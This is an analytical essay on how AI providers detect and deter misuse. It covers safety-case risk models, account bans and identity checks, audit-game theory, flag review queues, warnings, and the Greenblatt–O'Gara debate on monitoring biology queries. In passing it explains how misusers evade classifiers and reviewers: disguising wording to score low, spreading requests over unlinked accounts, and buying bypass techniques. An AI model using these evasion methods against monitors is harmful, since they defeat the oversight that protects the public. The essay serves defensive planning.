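The last step estimates how much harm the AI system adds. Suppose a misuser needs 60 answers and can get three a day, so the project takes 20 days without safeguards. If getting around the safeguards adds 40 days, the misuser is as likely to have succeeded after 60 days as after 20 days without safeguards. The developer combines this with estimates of how long people are willing to keep trying, how many make an attempt each year and how much damage a success would cause, then subtracts the harm that would happen without the AI system.

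Clymer and colleagues give no figure for the time a ban adds, but that time could easily determine the result. If a misuser loses nine accounts for each answer, 60 answers require 540 replacements. Replacing them takes 45 hours at five minutes each, but 1,080 hours, or 27 weeks of full-time work, at two hours each.

The safety case covers only novices with less than $30,000. A novice who spent $30,000 on accounts at $10 each would get 3,000 accounts, enough for about 333 answers at the same rate of loss. At $500 each, the same money would buy 60 accounts, enough for six or seven answers. A provider could check what resellers charge for its accounts, much as the hypothetical developer buys black-market bypass techniques that a novice could afford.

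The model makes six assumptions:

- A novice needs at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed and spread evenly over time.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The AI system affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Misusers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, only more slowly.
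- They want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of these assumptions are false but think a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. The second and third are weakest when misusers share techniques, since one discovery can make many attempts succeed together and attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

The safety case also has to allow for safeguards that fail after release. In one simulation, a technique that defeats all of them appears suddenly, and the risk takes three months to pass the developer's limit. The developer allows itself one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access, so it acts in time. Both figures are illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary. The argument doesn't cover harm that a misuser can cause within days, or organised groups, which the distillation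 campaigns show can replace thousands of accounts.

A rate limit would mainly slow the novice's search for a technique that works. Once the novice has found one, the limit would do little to slow further progress, because three answers a day is far below any limit that ordinary customers would accept.

### Privacy and access

Identity checks require someone to handle passports and photographs, which thieves could steal. The checks also make it harder to ask an AI system anonymously about an illness, an abusive partner or a repressive government. Anthropic says it uses the data only to check identity, not to train models, according to Times of AI, but users have to trust that promise. A provider can reduce these problems by asking for documents only when an account looks suspicious or its user wants access to dangerous abilities. It could also let an outside company confirm that someone is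 a real person who has not been banned before, without passing on their name.

Restricted programmes can exclude capable people who lack a well-known employer, such as independent researchers and scientists at small institutions. Providers can reply that the alternative may be to block these abilities for everyone, which is a good reason to have a programme but not to limit it to large institutions. Applicants could offer references or evidence of past work instead.

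Mistaken bans are the most serious access problem. The campaign group No AI Lockout complains that ordinary users who lose their accounts have only "a form and silence". Anthropic overturned about 3.3% of the bans that users appealed in the second half of 2025 and 10.6% in the first half of 2026. The increase could mean that it made more mistakes or got better at correcting them. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that people banned from its consumer plans for breaking the usage policy can still log in to export their data, which limits what they lose.

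Mistaken bans do more harm when accounts are harder to replace. A misuser with 20 spare accounts barely notices a ban, while an honest customer may lose a tool they use for work. If the provider also checks identities, the honest customer can't just open another account. Providers with stronger identity checks should therefore spend more on warnings before a ban and on prompt appeals afterwards.

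## Human review of flagged queries

Reviewers are the part of a provider's defences most like a patrol, because a person can read only one exchange at a time and must leave others unread. But reviewers usually read an exchange after the model has answered, too late to stop an attack as a patrol can. This makes them closer to auditors, who check records after the event and rely on punishment to deter people.

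### Choosing inspections and punishments together

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) considers a hospital that wants to stop employees from looking at patients' records without good reason. As in a security game, the hospital commits to a probability of inspecting each target. It also sets a punishment *x*, which lowers an employee's covered payoff by that amount. The hospital's expected payoff has the usual form, minus *ax*. It loses this amount even if it never catches anyone, because heavy punishments create a fearful workplace. An AI provider has a similar loss if biologists stop asking legitimate questions for fear of a ban.

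Suppose the provider in the two-domain example can add a punishment *x* to the 2 units that a misuser loses when inspected. Each unit of punishment lowers the provider's payoff by 0.25, and the misuser breaks ties in the provider's favour.

| Added punishment | Coverage of A | Misuser expects | Loss from misuse | Cost of punishing | Provider's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
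| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 2.10 |
| 3.7 | 0.585 | Just below 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The moderate punishment is worse than none because the misuser still attacks and punishing also burdens the provider. The severe one works because the misuser gives up. The best punishment is therefore hard to find by trial and error, since results can get worse before they get better. Blocki and colleagues devised an algorithm that comes as close as desired to the best combination. Their paper is theoretical, with no data and no comparison with simpler rules. A provider may also be unable to punish severely enough, since a banned misuser only needs to get a new account.

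*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for several inspectors, some of whom lack the expertise or authority to check certain targets. This matters for AI because a reviewer who can recognise a phishing e-mail may be unable to judge a question about virology. A provider that can review 500 queries a day may be able to review only 20 in its most dangerous domain.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study many people who may lie to get a benefit. In their example, an honest low claim is worth 1, a false high claim is worth 2, and anyone caught lying loses 4. Honesty is the better choice only if the agency checks more than a quarter of high claims. At exactly a quarter, the agency's worst-case payoff is 0.25, but just above that it jumps to almost 1.9. A provider that checks whether people applying for restricted access really are biologists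 could face a similar threshold, where checking slightly too few applicants could be almost as bad as checking none.

### A queue of 5,000 flags

In an illustrative example, a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, and its classifier flags 5,000 of them. Ten of the 10 million are harmful, and the classifier flags eight of those. Only one flag in 625 is correct, so reviewers who can read 500 flags a day and choose them at random will find 0.8 harmful exchanges a day on average.

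They could instead read the highest-scoring exchanges first. Suppose five of the eight harmful exchanges are in the top 250 and six are in the top 500. Later, misusers learn to word their requests so that none score in the top 500.

| Which 500 flags reviewers read | Harmful exchanges found per day at first | After misusers learn to score low |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenth | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Highest scores | 6 | 0 |
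| Top 250, plus 250 random picks from the rest | 5.2 | 0.4 |

The split reduces finds by less than one a day at first, and reviewers still find some misuse after misusers adapt. It also helps the provider interpret its results. If reviewers read only the highest-scoring queries, a fall from six finds a day to none could look like successful deterrence. With the split, finds among the random picks would rise from about five a month to 13, which would suggest that the misusers were still active.

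A security game would base the split on what misusers want. Suppose a plainly worded request ranks in the top 500 flags and is worth 10 to a misuser. A disguised one ranks among the other 4,500 and is worth 6, because disguises make answers worse. A misuser whose request is reviewed loses 10 with either wording. Misusers can then expect at best 8 if reviewers choose at random and 6 if they read the highest scores first. Under the best plan, reviewers read about 133 of the top 500 and 367 of the others, so misusers expect 4.7 from either wording.

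However, this plan would find fewer than two harmful exchanges a day among misusers who have not yet adapted, while reviewing the highest scores would find six. It therefore seems sensible to start with the highest scores and a random sample, and to move reviewers towards lower scores when the sample contains more misuse there.

### Ordering security alerts

Computer security teams have long had this problem. When attackers broke into the American retailer Target in 2013, its systems raised alarms, but staff missed them among all the others. *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, by Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, presents a game for prioritizing such alerts, developed with advice from the US Air Force. The Air Force's systems generate millions of alerts a day. Thousands remain after automatic screening, and most of those are false.

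In the game, the attacker chooses a system and a method of attack. Each method triggers alerts of different severity with known probabilities, such as 80% high, 15% medium and 5% low. The defender commits to the share of each kind of alert that each analyst will investigate. Analysts differ in speed and skill, so the chance of detection depends on which analyst gets an alert as well as on how many alerts the team investigates. The best schedule is hard to compute because analysts must finish whole alerts. An analyst who needs 40% of a shift per alert can finish only two in a shift.

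Schlenker and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated games with 20 systems and ten analysts. The defender lost between 1 and 10 for an undetected attack and nothing for a detected one. With four types of alert, the average loss was 7.52 under the game's schedule, 9.09 under the usual rule of reading the most critical alerts first, and 9.65 under random assignment. The game's schedule reduced the average loss by 17% compared with the usual rule.

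This is one of the few direct comparisons with simple rules, but it used no real alerts, and the simulated attacker always knew the schedule and responded perfectly. The usual rule would do better against an attacker who had not worked it out. Even the best schedule had high losses. Because no attack could cause a loss of more than 10, those losses mean that it detected fewer than a quarter of attacks on average, so ordering alerts well cannot make up for a severe shortage of analysts.

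### A quick look before the full review

In *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games*, Liu and Shen add a first stage that takes few resources, in which the defender investigates some targets for clues. Clues are more likely at the target under attack, but they can also appear elsewhere or not appear at all. The defender then audits every target with a clue and the others with some lower probability.

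Suppose a full review in the illustrative queue takes ten minutes, so 500 reviews take 5,000 minutes. In a one-minute look, reviewers find something suspicious in 90% of harmful exchanges and 10% of harmless ones. They could spend half their time on quick looks at 2,500 random flags and the other half on full reviews of the roughly 250 that seem suspicious. They would then find 45% of the flagged harmful exchanges, or 3.6 a day, instead of 0.8.

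These assumptions are favourable, near the end of Liu and Shen's tested range where investigation is accurate and uses few resources. In their simulations, each of 100 random games, even a small investigation budget clearly improved the defender's results over a standard security game with the same audit budget. In another test, the first stage saved more auditing resources than it used. They did not compare their method with simple rules such as auditing the most valuable targets first, and the games used no real audit data.

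A provider could have another AI model take the quick look, but misusers might learn to fool it, just as they learn to fool a classifier. This is harder if they cannot tell which of the two stages let them through.

### Warning users before they go ahead

An auditor can also influence people before they act. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies staff access to patients' records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. When an employee makes a suspicious attempt to open a record, such as a neighbour's, the system may warn them that the access could be investigated, then ask whether they want to continue. At the end of each day, auditors check some of the accesses.

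The payoffs for one of their alert types show why this can help. An attacker who opens the record gets 400 if nobody audits the access and −2,000 if someone does. The auditor gets −400 without an audit and 100 with one. The attacker will give up if the chance of an audit is at least one in six, but the auditor can check only one access in ten.

- **Without warnings**, the attacker expects 0.1 × (−2,000) + 0.9 × 400 = 160 and goes ahead. The auditor expects −350.
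- **With warnings**, the system warns a random 60% of these users, and auditors check only people who went ahead after a warning. The chance of an audit after a warning is then one in six, so a warned attacker quits. The other 40% see no warning and face no audit. The attacker still expects 0.4 × 400 = 160, but the auditor now expects only −160.

The auditor's loss falls by more than half with the same number of audits, before counting the cost of honest employees who also quit.

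Yan and colleagues tested the method using records of about 10.75 million accesses over 56 working days, which produced roughly 460 alerts a day. In these records, 18.6% of users quit when they saw a warning. If the hospital lost little each time an honest user quit, warnings improved the auditor's expected result by 16% with a budget of 30 audits a day, 47% with 50 and 77% with 70. With a greater loss per honest user who quit and a larger reserve for investigating repeat attempts, the gains were 3%, 31% and 62%.

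The traffic was real, but the attackers were simulated and an expert helped set the payoffs. The baseline was again a game-based schedule, this time without warnings, so the percentages do not measure the gain over a simple rule.

An attacker can exploit the scheme by quitting after every warning and waiting for an attempt without one. Yan and colleagues reply that quitting marks the employee as suspicious, so auditors can set aside 1% to 5% of their budget for people who try again. This works in a hospital, where each employee has one login, but a misuser of an AI system can quit on one account and try again on another unless the provider links the two.

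*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised more block notices in June 2026. Users see AI providers' block notices only after a request has been blocked. A warning like the one in the hospital study would come before the answer, so users could withdraw the request or explain why they need it.

### How review adds up

With a random sample of 1% of exchanges, instead of the 2% in the earlier example, the probability that reviewers read at least one of 100 harmful exchanges is

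1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

Reviewing a random 1% of exchanges would catch a misuser who has 300 harmful exchanges with a probability of 95%. But at 10 million exchanges a day, that would take 100,000 reviews a day. The 500 reviews in the example would cover 0.005% of traffic and would catch a misuser who has 100 harmful exchanges with a probability of 0.5%.

Flags make cumulative detection practical when reviewers have limited time. The classifier flags 80% of harmful exchanges, and reviewers read a tenth of the flagged exchanges, so each harmful exchange has an 8% chance of being reviewed. After only 12 harmful exchanges, the chance that reviewers have seen at least one is again 63%.

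A misuser can avoid most of the effect of review by spreading the work over more accounts. If the misuser sends one harmful exchange from each of 100 unlinked accounts, a 1% review rate still gives a 63% chance that a reviewer sees at least one of them. But the misuser loses only about one account and can finish the project with the others. If the provider can link the accounts, finding one may expose all 100. An investigator may therefore achieve more by spending a day linking accounts than by reading another batch of flags.

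### Is it enough to read a small share?

In 2023 the AI safety researchers Aidan O'Gara and Ryan Greenblatt debated how much a provider could rely on this kind of review. O'Gara thought providers needed classifiers that were much harder to fool. Greenblatt thought providers could prevent catastrophic misuse without such classifiers, at least for biological weapons, if people audited a small share of the most suspicious queries.

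Greenblatt's argument ran roughly as follows:

1. A group without top experts would probably need at least hundreds of answers to build a biological weapon.
2. The provider can offer advanced biology only through a separate service that checks users' identities, so few people will have more than one account.
3. Several different monitors score each query, and experts read the most suspicious 0.1%.
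4. If the monitors send just 5% of a misuser's harmful queries to the experts, the chance of catching someone who sends 100 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.
5. The provider bans anyone it catches and reports them to the police. Misusers get no earlier sign that they have failed, so they cannot practise against the monitors.

O'Gara replied that the plan still depended on automated monitors, and that attacks on such systems often succeeded at least half the time. Without reliable monitors, people would have to read far more. O'Gara estimated that for a typical ChatGPT subscriber paying $20 a month, reading every query would cost $6.25 at wages of $5 an hour and $18.75 at $15 an hour. Greenblatt answered that those attackers had probably been able to practise, and that the plan needed only a 5% catch rate. O'Gara accepted that systems of the time could probably achieve this, but worried that attacks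 using images might get past monitors more than 95% of the time. If the catch rate fell to 1%, the chance of catching someone within 100 queries would fall to 63%.

The calculation depends heavily on whether misses are independent. If each query independently has a 5% chance of reaching an expert, almost nobody can send 100 unnoticed. But if 5% of misusers use a wording that the monitors always catch and the rest use one that they always miss, the provider catches only 5% of misusers, however many queries they send. Real cases will fall in between. Secrecy helps because misusers can't tell which wordings the monitors miss. A provider that also blocks requests openly should therefore have its silent monitors look for different signs from those that trigger a block.

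Greenblatt discussed two other limits. First, if more than 200 groups tried, at least one would probably get through even if each had a 99.4% chance of being caught. The provider could respond by closing the service or paying for more review once several investigations were open. Second, if a weapon needed only ten good answers, a 5% chance of catching each one would stop just 40% of attempts.

Detection has improved a great deal since then. Anthropic's latest published classifier for weapons of mass destruction flags 0.05% of traffic, half the share Greenblatt proposed to read. OpenAI's safeguards caught 94.8% of harmful biology cases in a difficult test, far above 5%. Providers also now routinely ban misusers, which O'Gara believed Anthropic was not doing in 2023. But catch rates measured in tests fall once misusers adapt.

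It has also become easier to estimate how many reviewers a company would need. Reading all of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages at 15 seconds each would take about 1.3 million people working eight-hour days, while reading 0.05% of them would take about 650. A large company could afford 650 reviewers, but 15 seconds is far too short for a difficult biology question.

Greenblatt's argument therefore looks stronger than it did in 2023 for projects in which a user with a verified identity needs hundreds of answers. It is much weaker for ordinary accounts, which a misuser can replace, and for harm that needs only a few answers. Better classifiers help in all these cases, so O'Gara's advice to improve them was sound even if the plan could work without the improvement.

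### Mistakes, fatigue and delay

A defender may not deliver the coverage it planned, a problem known as execution uncertainty. In Boston it arose when someone called a patrol crew away. Reviewers can be absent, fail to recognise what they read or reach it too late. Suppose the provider plans to review 10% of flags, but staff get through only 90% of the planned work, recognise 80% of the harm they read and act in time in 70% of those cases. The effective rate is then

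10% × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 5%.

In the illustrative queue, the chance of catching a misuser within 12 harmful exchanges falls from 63% to 39%. It would fall further if reviewers' mistakes were correlated, because a disguise that fools a reviewer once will probably fool them again.

Mistakes also affect honest users. Suppose reviewers wrongly judge 1% of harmless exchanges to be misuse. If they read a random tenth of the flags, they will wrongly accuse about five users a day and correctly identify 0.64 harmful exchanges, or nearly eight false accusations for each correct one. Asking a second person to confirm each proposed ban would add only about six reviews a day. If the two reviewers made independent mistakes, this would cut wrongful bans to about one every 20 days. The gain would be smaller in practice, since both reviewers may misjudge the same misleading conversation.

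Fatigue is a particular concern when harmful exchanges are so rare, because a reviewer who reads hundreds of harmless exchanges for each harmful one may stop expecting to find any. The provider can measure this by secretly adding known harmful examples to the queue. Adding ten a day would give 200 results in 20 working days, enough to estimate a recognition rate of 80% to within about three percentage points. Over the same period, a random tenth of the real flags would contain only about 16 harmful exchanges.

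Reviewers can avoid long delays by choosing from recent flags and letting the rest expire, rather than reading the oldest first. If 5,000 flags arrive each day and reviewers read 500, after 30 days there will be 135,000 unread flags, or 270 days of work. Greenblatt suggested temporarily pausing access for users who have many queries waiting for review. This limits the harm from delay, but it lets the classifier's mistakes interrupt honest users' work before anyone has checked the flags.

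### What providers disclose

Providers publish more about their automated tools than about their reviewers. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says in its overview that specially instructed or trained versions of Claude look for different kinds of harm at the same time. It also describes user reports and action against accounts, but the figures are in separate templates. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires reports on both automated tools and human moderators, as OpenAI acknowledges in the letter accompanying its 2025 report.

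The best public evidence on mistaken bans comes from appeals. Anthropic (2025) reported 35,000 appeals in the first half of that year, and the company overturned about 3% of the appealed bans. That share rose to nearly 11% in the first half of 2026. But users appealed only about 3.5% of bans in the latest figures (Anthropic, 2026). The company made about 42,000 mistakes in those six months if all the other bans were correct, and about 1.2 million if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The true number is probably in between, because misusers have less reason to appeal, but some honest users will not bother either.

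For comparison, online platforms in the EU reversed around 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). Those decisions included removing posts and making them less visible, so the reversal rate is weak evidence of how accurate AI providers' bans are.

Anthropic's enforcement figures do not show how long a flagged exchange waits for a reviewer or how long an appeal takes. A campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested OpenAI's European reporting form with an account posing as a 13-year-old girl. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the 20 reports, according to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The sample is small, and a missing reply doesn't prove that nobody read the report, but the sender couldn't tell whether anyone had.

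More useful disclosures would include the number of reviewers in each specialist field, the typical waiting time and the share of planted examples that reviewers recognise. A provider could publish these as averages without helping misusers much.

Review also reduces users' privacy. Greenblatt thought that people should not expect their queries to powerful models to be private, any more than they would expect e-mails to a contractor to be. This is reasonable for a company using a restricted biology service, but less so for someone asking a chatbot about an illness. Providers can hide names and other personal details until a reviewer finds probable misuse. They should also audit the reviewers, who, like the hospital staff in the study by Yan and colleagues, have access to private records and sometimes have a motive to open records they shouldn't.

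### Learning from what reviewers read

Reviewers' decisions also provide labels for training the next classifier. In the illustrative queue, more than 99% of flags are false, so reviewers quickly learn which harmless requests the classifier wrongly flags. They learn much less about the misuse it misses, because two of the ten harmful exchanges each day are among nearly ten million unflagged ones. If reviewers read 100 random unflagged exchanges every day, they would find a harmful one about every 137 years.

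The rangers in the poaching trials could correct their biased records by visiting unfamiliar ground, but they had far fewer places to search and far more to find than a provider's reviewers do. A provider needs a second way to narrow the search, such as user reports or a detector that works differently from the first. If a second detector picked out 1,000 unflagged exchanges a day, including one of the two harmful ones, reviewers who read 100 of them each day would find a harmful one every ten days on average. Anthropic's self-assessment method could serve as the second detector.

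The provider should also record how it chose each exchange for review. Each harmful exchange found in a random tenth of the flags represents about ten harmful exchanges among all the flags, but one chosen for its high score may not represent any others.
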